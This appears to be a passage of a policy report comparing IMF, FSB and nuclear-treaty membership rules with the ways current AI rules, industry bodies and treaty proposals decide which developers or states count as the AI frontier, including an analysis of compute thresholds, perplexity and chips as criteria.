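If an IMF review ends in deadlock, every share stays as it was, so members who would lose from a change only have to wait. The bank scores produce a new list each November whether or not governments agree, so a government that dislikes the result has to argue for an exception. Supervisors can use their judgement to add a bank or change its bucket, but under the standard they should do so rarely and explain why.

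The IMF and the FSB also differ in who decides. The IMF's members vote on a distribution in which some of them will lose influence. At the FSB, officials decide which banks to list, and the banks have no vote. The banks supply the data, but supervisors can inspect their books. The Basel Committee (2025) publishes the sample totals and each bank's indicators, so an outsider can recalculate a score. No AI developer publishes comparable figures about its training runs.

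A third difference is that a larger IMF quota is mostly a privilege, although the member has to pay for it, while a place on the bank list is mostly a burden. No bank lobbies to keep its place after its score has fallen. Banks try to lower their scores, which suggests that the burden outweighs any cheaper borrowing they may get because investors expect a government to rescue a listed bank. These efforts can undermine a list that imposes duties. Because the score mostly uses year-end figures, a bank can shrink some of its business in December and expand again in January. The Basel Committee proposed in March 2024 to use averages over the year instead. An AI developer could similarly time its releases around a testing date.

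Politics also affects the list, because governments negotiate the formula, though it is then applied automatically each year. In 2022, after pressure from Europe, the Basel Committee allowed supervisors to consider a second score for banks in the euro area's banking union that treats business between the union's countries as domestic. This can put a European bank in a lower bucket. Europe had a reasonable case, since the union has a common supervisor, but no bank in Asia or America could benefit.

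An AI body that listed companies could also attach duties to its list and use a formula to decide who is on it. Governments could agree on a score, list the developers that pass it, and require each of them to accept inspections and tests before release. This would be harder with states, because the FSB's list has force only through national regulators with legal power over the banks, and nobody has that power over the United States or China. If the list named states, they would have to consent to the duties, and the most powerful ones could refuse, as Congress has refused to act on the IMF's increase. The bank list also doesn't settle who should write the rules. The FSB's own members are governments and institutions chosen mostly through the G20, and their seats don't depend on a score.

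### Lipscy on members who can go elsewhere

The political scientist Phillip Lipscy offers another explanation in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017). He argues that whether an institution adapts depends on how easily dissatisfied members can get the same service elsewhere. If they can leave for a rival or set one up, they have bargaining power, and the institution has to accommodate them or lose business. If no rival is practical, countries that benefit from the old distribution can ignore complaints.

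Lipscy's main comparison is between the IMF and the World Bank, which lends for development. Governments founded both in 1944, in the same negotiations, with nearly the same members and similar weighted voting. But anyone with money can lend for a road or a power station, and regional development banks and national aid agencies do. Rescuing a country in a financial crisis takes very large reserves, and works best if most of the world contributes and all the main creditors accept the same terms. Because the World Bank faces more competition, Lipscy expects it to adjust its voting shares sooner, and finds that they have followed members' economic weight more closely than the IMF's have.

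Japan is Lipscy's best-known example. It had the second-largest market economy in the world from the late 1960s and became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984. It reached second place at the IMF only through a review agreed in 1990, and it shared that place with Germany. In 1997 Japan proposed an Asian monetary fund, which would have been a real alternative to the IMF, but the United States and China opposed it and the plan collapsed. Under the regional arrangement that Asian governments later built, a country still needs an IMF programme to draw most of the money available to it. This fits Lipscy's view that the IMF is hard to replace.

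Later events at the World Bank also partly fit this pattern. In April 2018 its shareholders approved a $13 billion capital increase that gave China and other large emerging economies more votes, according to AFP's *World Bank shareholders approve $13 bln capital increase* (2018). China had by then helped to found two new development banks, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the New Development Bank, and the threat of going elsewhere may have helped it. But the deal took three years of hard negotiation, and China had to accept higher charges on its loans in exchange for the votes.

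The two voting systems are less alike than they look, which weakens the comparison. The World Bank's articles let members increase its capital with three-quarters of the votes, while changing IMF quotas takes 85%. The United States can therefore block a realignment alone at the IMF but can't formally do so at the Bank. This rule could explain part of the difference that Lipscy attributes to outside options. Two institutions are too few to separate the causes, so he also examines other organisations, but those differ from one another in many more ways.

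China's position today raises a further doubt about Lipscy's reasoning. China has about 6% of the votes in both the IMF and the World Bank, far below its share of the world economy. The World Bank has revised its shares more often than the IMF, but China's share there is not much closer to its economic weight. Countries in a crisis also have more alternatives to the IMF than they once did, because China's central bank now lends through currency swaps. By Lipscy's reasoning, that should have made the IMF more willing to adjust its shares, but its 2023 review changed none of them.

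His argument is still useful for AI bodies, but its implications depend on how easily a body can be replaced. A forum for discussion or technical standards is easy to copy, and WAICO shows that dissatisfied states will set up a rival. The members of such a forum therefore have good reason to revise its membership before dissatisfied states leave. A body that controlled access to advanced chips or to the best models would be much harder to replace, so on Lipscy's account its early members could resist revision for years. They could not do so with an outsider that could build frontier models without the body's help. They would need its consent to any limit on training, so they would have to offer it a seat on terms it could accept.

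## How current AI rules decide who counts as frontier

AI has no equivalent of the yearly bank list, but several rules already separate frontier developers from other companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence names six companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, judges applicants against written criteria, while the European Union, California and New York use training compute. Most of these rules impose duties rather than grant votes, but all of them require a way to decide who has frontier capability.

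### Six names on the White House Accord

President Trump and six executives signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Despite its title, the accord is about AI in general. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

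The text sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then test the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards for the industry.

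Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, recounts that Zuckerberg's idea came out of a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg sent round a draft before a White House lunch on AI, and Huang helped gather support among the guests. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed. In practice, then, membership depended on being invited and being willing to sign.

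The result still fits the measurements well. Apart from Nvidia, the signatories are the same five developers that met the six-month rule on Epoch AI's scores in late May 2026. A well-informed host can evidently draw up a reasonable list without an index. But no Chinese company signed, although Moonshot had moved in and out of the six-month group during the year.

Nvidia's place is harder to justify from the text. It trains models, but it matters to the frontier mainly because it makes the chips. Microsoft and Amazon rent out a large part of the computing power that frontier models run on and sell other companies' models through their clouds. If holding the capability means running models at scale, both have a stronger claim to a place than some of the companies that signed.

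Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describe the accord's terms but mention no rule for adding or removing a company. Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", which suggests that other companies may join, presumably by asking the White House.

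In December, the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the same six companies and agreed on deadlines with them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company will form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the technical controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no penalties, so a company that missed every deadline would apparently still be a member.

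A list of names is quick to make and doesn't rely on scores that someone could dispute. The risk of entrenchment comes from the signatories' regular meetings. The accord mentions that laws or regulations may eventually follow. If Congress then adopted the standards the signatories had written, later developers would have to obey rules made by six established companies, one of which supplies chips to most of the others. The government may also develop its own view. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October with 120 days to do its work. It asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk that covers "model control and accountability". Any resulting law would probably have to define a frontier developer, which the accord has avoided by naming six companies.

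### What the Frontier Model Forum asks of applicants

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Two of these first six members are the companies that came to the White House lunch but didn't sign the accord, while two signatories, Nvidia and xAI, were not among the six. The memberships probably differ mostly because the two bodies wanted different things from their members.

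Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out three criteria.

- **Capability.** The company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.
- **Safety record.** It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models carry risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It also needs review processes that can delay or suspend a release, and evidence that it supports safety research, including outside evaluations.
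- **Contribution.** It must take part in the Forum's work and help pay for its safety efforts for at least three years.

The Forum's capability criterion is loose. The page's introduction says that the Forum wants companies able to develop *and* deploy frontier systems, but the criterion itself says develop *or* deploy. A cloud company that serves another developer's model to millions of customers, without training any itself, qualifies under the criterion's wording but not the introduction's. The page also sets no score, amount of compute or distance from the leader, so the Forum has to decide case by case what "frontier" means.

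That flexibility lets the Forum keep its criteria when a benchmark becomes too easy or a developer finds a cheaper way to train. The Forum can also consider evidence that no public index includes, such as an applicant's unreleased models. But the applicant supplies the evidence, outsiders can't check it, and the companies that pay for the Forum have an interest in who joins them. A rejected applicant would have no published number to cite.

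A developer with the best model in the world would fail the safety criterion if it had no process for delaying a release. This is sensible for a group that develops shared safety practices, because members who already take the risks seriously will get more done together. But the criterion would be a poor rule for an agreement to restrain dangerous development, since it leaves out the developers whose restraint matters most.

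The page gives no procedure for removing a company. A member that fell far behind the frontier could presumably stay as long as it kept paying and taking part. The Forum presents the three-year minimum only as a commitment by the member, though the end of that period would be a natural time to check whether each member still qualifies.

### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This criterion is relative to the frontier, but Article 51 also sets an absolute threshold by presuming that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

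A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and doesn't present systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Commission can also designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider:

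- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end-users.

The two measures of reach undercount users of open-weight models. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own servers doesn't register with DeepSeek, so a widely used model could have few registered users.

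The developer of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it and take it off the list six months after designation, if the request gives new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer can ask again six months later. The Act gives this right only to developers of designated models. The compute used to train a model can't go down, so a model that qualified on compute is most likely to come off the list after the notification stage if the threshold is raised.

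The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states sit, objects within a set period. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Developers have no vote on the change, which makes the EU's threshold far easier to change than IMF quotas or the NPT's cutoff date. The Commission must also publish a current list of the models with systemic risk, though it can withhold confidential business information.

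### California's and New York's line at 10²⁶

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only "large" frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

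The revenue test spares small companies some paperwork, but revenue is a poor sign of danger. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train the most capable model in the world and not count as large. Unlike the rest of the law, the test updates itself. A company that earned $600 million last year and $400 million this year stops counting as large without any official having to remove it, though it remains a frontier developer because it has trained a frontier model.

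From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. It is to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the rules will apply, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. Both aims are easier to meet with a simple number known before training begins. The department can only recommend changes, so if the legislature does nothing, the old definitions remain in force, as the old shares do after a deadlocked IMF review.

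The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. It also addressed distillation directly, covering any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from May 2026, gives New York's threshold as 10²⁶ FLOP and doesn't mention distillation. This suggests that the distillation clause was dropped, although a short summary could have left it out.

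Even in its original form, the clause would have covered few newcomers. The act imposed duties on "large developers", meaning those that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. A newcomer that spent $6 million on distilling a leading model would have made a frontier model under the act without becoming a large developer. The clause mainly covered the smaller models that leading companies distil from their own large ones.

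The EU's law lets officials designate a model on other grounds, and Sexton points out that neither state law explicitly does. The states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was also much more selective at first. By June 2025, only a handful of models had passed it, while at least 30 had passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. That difference will shrink if the projections Sexton cites are right. They put 357 models above the EU's threshold by 2030 and 239 above the states', about two-thirds as many.

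### GPT-4 above the line, DeepSeek-V3.2 below it

Epoch AI's table gives both training compute and a capability score for some models, so readers can check how well the legal thresholds sort those models by capability.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 | Yes | No |
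| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | No | No |

GPT-4 used about twice the EU's threshold for training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 used less than half the threshold, a fifth of what GPT-4 used, but scores 20.5 points higher. That difference is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Uncertainty in the scores can't explain DeepSeek-V3.2's lead over GPT-4, since GPT-4's confidence interval ends at 134.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2's begins at 143.3.

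Moving the threshold can't correct this. A rule of the form "compute greater than *T*" includes DeepSeek-V3.2 only if *T* is below 4.2 × 10²⁴ and excludes GPT-4 only if *T* is at least 2.1 × 10²⁵. No value of *T* does both. The Commission could lower the threshold to cover both models or raise it to cover neither.

Efficiency gains are one cause. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design reduces computation, and data and training methods also improved in the 2.7 years between the two releases. Because the newer model did better with a fifth of the compute, the compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen by a factor of at least 5^(1/2.7), or 1.8, per year. To keep the EU's threshold at the same level of performance, the Commission would have to cut it by almost half every year.

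Training compute doesn't account for all of the gain. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 in its "thinking" mode, whereas GPT-4 answers almost immediately. A reasoning model gets some of its capability from the extra compute it uses each time it answers, but the laws count only training compute.

Distillation also breaks the link between training compute and capability, because a student model benefits from the compute spent on its teacher, which doesn't count toward the student's total. The EU AI Act does count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this adds very little. Alibaba's alleged exchanges with Claude might have contained 150 billion tokens. Generating each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a teacher with 100 billion active parameters would have needed about 3 × 10²² FLOP to write them, or 0.3% of the Act's threshold. Nobody knows how much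 DeepSeek-V3.2 owes to distillation, so the table can't separate this effect from the efficiency gains.

The thresholds also sort models of similar age poorly, so the problem is not limited to comparisons with a model as old as GPT-4. Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B came out 16 days apart. If Epoch's estimates are right, Grok 4 took about a hundred times as much compute, yet it scores only 1.6 points higher, a gap well within the uncertainty. GPT-5 scores higher than Grok 4 but falls below the American threshold. Epoch labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and GPT-5 would cross the threshold if OpenAI used 50% more compute than Epoch estimates. Public benchmarks also tend to overstate the capabilities of Chinese open-weight models, but even a generous correction would leave Qwen3-235B far closer to Grok 4 than a hundredfold difference in compute suggests.

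The states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP probably excludes newer open-weight models too. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it on about 16 trillion tokens would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. DeepSeek used nearly that many tokens for V3 in 2024, so K3 may well be above the EU's threshold. Reaching the states' threshold would have taken about 160 trillion tokens or an enormous amount of reinforcement learning.

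### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept all this and reply that the threshold is only a first filter. It spares thousands of small developers any scrutiny, and a company can tell before training begins whether the law will apply. No capability test can offer that, because there is nothing to test until the model exists. The largest training runs are also where new dangerous abilities will probably appear first, as Pilz and colleagues argued. On this view, a regulator should use compute to decide which models to examine, then test what those models can do.

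A good defence of the EU's rule is that a developer can argue for an exception if the compute threshold catches a harmless model, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that the threshold misses. DeepSeek-V3.2 would be a plausible candidate, since benchmark results are among the grounds for designation. But designation takes more work, because somebody has to notice the model, collect evidence and defend the decision, whereas a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission itself.

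The defence that a compute threshold is only a first filter is weaker for California and New York because, on Sexton's account, neither state has a second filter. A model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP falls outside their frontier rules however capable it is. Most of the models the rules miss will come from developers that have found a way to match last year's frontier models with less compute, so coverage will get worse as capability spreads.

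The two obvious ways to adjust the threshold also conflict. Raising it would keep regulators from spending their time on systems that nobody considers advanced any more as more models exceed it, but falling training costs are a reason to lower it. If the EU adopted the American threshold, Grok 4 would be the only model in the table to exceed it, and GPT-5, the highest scorer, would fall below it.

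Sexton calls compute a workable proxy for now but wants legal definitions to be dynamic and, ideally, based on capability. A capability-based definition would fix the ordering of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but it would also require a published test. Sexton's memo illustrates the need for one. It lists seven frontier models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, without giving the standard they had to meet. It omits Moonshot, although Kimi K2.6 was already out and ranked slightly above DeepSeek's V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. A regulator using such a list would soon have to explain to Mistral's competitors why they were left off when Mistral was included.

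### Who can add a company, and who can drop one

| Rule | How a newcomer gets in | How a member gets out |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No known procedure; in practice, by signing | No known procedure |
| Frontier Model Forum | The Forum accepts its evidence | No published rule for removal |
| EU AI Act | Its model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or the Commission designates it | The Commission accepts an exception, reassesses a designated model or raises the threshold |
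| California's SB 53 | It trains a model above 10²⁶ operations; it becomes "large" above $500 million in revenue | Its revenue falls, which ends only "large" status; otherwise the legislature changes the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | It trains a model above 10²⁶ operations | The legislature changes the law |

Moonshot is a useful test case because it arrived late and came close to the leaders. It can't join the accord unless someone in Washington wants it there, which is unlikely while the US government accuses it of copying Anthropic's models. It could apply to the Forum and would have a strong case on capability, so the decision would depend on its safety processes and on whether existing members wanted to admit a Chinese competitor. Moonshot doesn't have to be invited or admitted to fall under the EU's rule. If K3 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and Moonshot offers it in Europe, the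 presumption applies, and if it took less, the Commission can still act. California's rule would apply to Moonshot only if it trained a much larger model.

The EU can add a newcomer that nobody invited partly because being on its list, like being on the list of systemic banks, is a burden. Listed companies gain no influence, so they have no reason to keep others off, and they may even want a rival to face the same obligations. The accord's signatories have duties too, but they also meet regularly to write the industry's standards, and a larger group would give each company less say.

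Almost all of these rules make it harder to leave the frontier category than to enter it. GPT-4 remains above 10²⁵ FLOP long after models trained with less compute have overtaken it, and California counts a company as a frontier developer because of a model it once trained. This matters little as long as the label brings only paperwork. If governments used the same definitions to allocate seats in an international body, a developer could qualify with one very large training run and keep its seat for years without training another model near the frontier.

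## Proposals for AI bodies whose membership can change

Several researchers have designed international AI bodies that could take in new members as capability spreads. Most of these designs describe the founders in detail but leave later changes in membership to negotiation. Those with the clearest rules for joining and leaving mostly base membership on criteria such as compliance with safety standards, rather than on the ability to build frontier models.

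### MIRI's council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Any state could join the treaty, but an Executive Council would run it, and the council's only initial members would be the United States and China. The council would decide by consensus, so either could block a decision. MIRI's researchers expect the council to grow to include states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but they set no test for this criterion, which is about as vague as the ILO's "chief industrial importance".

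The researchers chose two founders because everyone else is far behind. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A third important holder could therefore appear before the treaty's first review conference, three years after the treaty takes effect. All parties may attend that conference, but only the council can amend the treaty. Other parties can send the council recommendations, which it is free to ignore.

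Even a state that won a council seat would have fewer rights than the founders, because other articles grant rights to the United States and China by name. Inspectors from both countries must approve, in person, every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's technical staff must also give both governments all the information they collect. A third member would need an amendment to get the same rights.

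A membership test based on building frontier models would clash with the treaty's purpose. The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of what DeepSeek used for V3.2. A state that trained a frontier model to earn a seat would be breaking the treaty, so newcomers would need some other leverage, such as chip factories. The same problem would arise in any body that halts development, because no state could join the list of model builders after the halt begins.

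A state can leave the treaty, but it must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025). Other parties could still use force against it, as a last resort, if it tried to build superintelligence. The articles on the council, amendments and withdrawal provide no way to remove a council member.

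*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a very different council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold permanent seats, and the parties elect ten other members from across the world's regions for two-year terms. Most decisions take a simple majority, so the five permanent members have no veto over ordinary business.

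The elected seats would turn over on schedule, without anyone having to measure capability. But the five permanent members are the same states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, and three of them (Britain, France and Russia) have no domestically owned developer near the AI frontier. Replacing them would require an amendment, which any party to the proposed treaty could block. Far fewer states can block an amendment to the NPT.

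MIRI's researchers prefer a small council because fewer parties have to agree before it can act. This makes the technical rules flexible. The head of the technical staff can change a compute threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the council must approve the change. Having only two vetoes keeps this process short, but those vetoes also protect the founders' own position.

### Certifying states for compliance

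*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions. A state would qualify by putting agreed safety standards into law and showing that it can enforce them, whether or not it has any AI developers. Certified states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips.

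Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that doesn't meet them. A country that falls short can also recover. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four countries helped its staff resolve a significant safety concern.

The spread of AI capability does much less damage to this kind of list. When a new developer appears in a certified state, that state's regulator already has a duty to supervise it. When one appears elsewhere, its government can join by meeting the same standards as existing members, none of whom has to give up a place.

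Trager and colleagues do, however, suggest giving the states with the most advanced AI industries a greater say on the organisation's board, and adjusting representation as other states catch up. Their model is the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves seats for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. The previous board decides which ten those are, so sitting members help to choose their successors. Trager and colleagues don't specify how or how often an AI body would measure advancement.

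The scheme also depends on the size of its members' markets. In a stricter version, a state must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified, so enforcement continues unless a government acts to stop it. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others might follow until the stricter version collapsed. Inspectors would therefore find it much harder to fail the United States than Kyrgyzstan. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. A company can use a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 to design a product without leaving any trace in the product.

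Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* relies on chips, which customs officers can find and count. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import large numbers of advanced AI chips only if it met an international agency's safeguards and kept track of the chips. Participating states could reassess a state they had refused if it later complied. Belfield doesn't say how they would vote on this, or what would happen if a supplying country withdrew.

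That last gap matters because the few countries the agreement needs must all take part. The main suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, at least at first. China could still regain access to chips by accepting the safeguards. He presents this as an improvement on export controls that offer no such path. He accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production, and that critics could attack it, as they have the NPT, for dividing the world into two classes.

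### The bridge powers and Intelsat

Capability can also be a reason to keep a state out. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a joint project of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing but not enough to sustain frontier development alone. This definition excludes the United States and China, which by their figures have about 75% and 15% of the world's AI computing power. The European Union has 5%. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that few countries could keep paying for such runs alone.

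The blueprint leaves the terms of membership to the founders. It mentions different levels of participation, from founding members to research partners, but has no rules for joining later, leaving or changing each member's share. If a French company reached the frontier without the partnership's help, France would arguably stop being a bridge power just when it had most to contribute. A member that left would also keep the secrets it had learned, and Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers protect their work mainly through trade secrets.

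They list Intelsat among their precedents, and its voting rule would fill part of this gap. Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American participant, the company Comsat, initially held 61% of it. Under the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, Intelsat recalculated each member's investment share every year based on its share of members' satellite traffic. The investment share determined how much capital a member contributed, how much of the revenue it received and how many votes it had on the board. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes.

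As other countries used the satellites more, the American share fell to roughly a quarter by the 1980s. Members could accept a smaller share because they got money back. If Intelsat had $1 billion of capital and a member's use fell from 10% to 8%, the members with rising shares would buy out $20 million of its investment. Members also had little reason to inflate their figures, since they paid for the traffic that counted toward their shares. An IMF member that loses quota share gets no comparable refund, and IMF members have to vote on every change.

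A bridge-power project could copy this by recalculating votes and payments each year based on each member's use of the shared computers. The same rule would work badly for a regulator, because the heaviest users of a dangerous model would get the most votes on whether to restrict it.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued for a coalition chosen by political system. Ryan (2026) criticizes the plan in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute. In Ryan's account, democracies would coordinate their AI regulation, share advanced chips and chipmaking technology with trusted partners, and restrict adversaries' access to them. Wider participation would be a long-term aspiration. The account includes no test of who counts as a democracy, no condition for widening the group, and no procedure for a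 member whose elections stop being free.

Supporters of such a coalition see it as preparation for talks with China. Anthropic argued in *2028* that engagement on safety is most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead. On this view, admitting China at the start would give away the coalition's bargaining power.

Ryan thinks the plan would fail at verification and lack legitimacy. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, and a coalition has access mainly to countries it already trusts. States are also less likely to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan would start a UN process on verification now and give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks a central role in setting the standards. Many of these are developing countries with weak health systems and poorly defended infrastructure.

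The verification point is strong, since China is the only country outside the coalition with developers near the frontier. Amodei himself accepted in July that safety tests would have to include China. But an open invitation wouldn't get inspectors into Chinese laboratories either. Ryan acknowledges that verification is hard, citing the 2001 collapse of talks on inspecting biological facilities, when the United States rejected the draft. But Ryan doesn't explain what would persuade China to agree to inspections. Ryan also points to the NPT as a treaty designed for rivals as well as friends, although China didn't join it until 1992.

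According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, the day after Amodei published his essay. This gave prospective members a more immediate reason for doubt. Before relying on such a coalition, an ally would want a written rule on when it could be cut off.

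### Perplexity as a measure of capability

A body that wants to test for capability needs a way to measure it. Benchmark scores can be too uncertain to settle close cases, and training compute misses capable models that needed little of it. Another possible measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is

exp[ −(1/*N*) Σₜ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) ],

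where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it a half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better.

For a membership test, this would spare the examiners from writing harder questions every year, because they would need only text that no model has seen, such as next month's newspapers. They would have to adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens, for example by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

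The main weakness of tying obligations to perplexity is that a model can become much more capable without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Developers could avoid the obligations by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can add abilities without lowering perplexity.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is probably an example of a capability gain that perplexity doesn't capture. Reinforcement learning made the model far better at mathematics, but it rewarded correct answers rather than better prediction of ordinary text, so perplexity probably improved little, if at all. A body that relied on perplexity could therefore have missed the change that made DeepSeek a serious competitor. Developers could also game the measure. One that wanted a seat could train heavily on text like the examiners', and one that wanted to avoid obligations could submit a version that predicts text badly but works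 well for customers.

### Do chips give a steadier criterion?

Control of chips seems to spread more slowly than the ability to build good models. Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls, cites a projection based on company plans that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures cover only the two companies, not all Chinese and American production. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

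Belfield's evidence supports this. Each of the sensitive items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one. Stockpiling chips doesn't help for long, because new generations soon make them uncompetitive. The five main supplying countries stayed the same throughout 2025 and 2026, while the number of developers matching GPT-5 grew quickly.

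So a list based on chips would be steadier, but a large and lasting gap in chips can produce quite a small gap in models. Suppose a follower has a fraction *s* of the leader's computing power, both use the same proportion of it for training, and the effective computing behind the best models grows by a factor *g* each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

ln(1/*s*) / ln *g* years.

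Training runs have grown at least fourfold a year. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Multiplying the two rates gives a *g* of about 12.

| Follower's computing power compared with the leader's | Implied lag |
|---|---|
| One-fifth (China and the United States, late 2025) | 8 months |
| 4% (Huawei and Nvidia, 2026) | 16 months |
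| 2% (Huawei and Nvidia, 2027) | 19 months |

The lag in the first row is within the range of published estimates, even though the calculation ignores distillation and differences in engineering skill. The other rows show roughly what might happen if China had to rely on Huawei's chips alone. Even a fiftyfold disadvantage would delay a follower by little more than a year and a half.

Chips are therefore a good criterion for a body meant to limit the largest training runs or the mass use of AI, since both need a lot of hardware. They are a poor guide to who has a model that can help make a weapon. A test based only on chip manufacturing would admit the Netherlands and leave out China.

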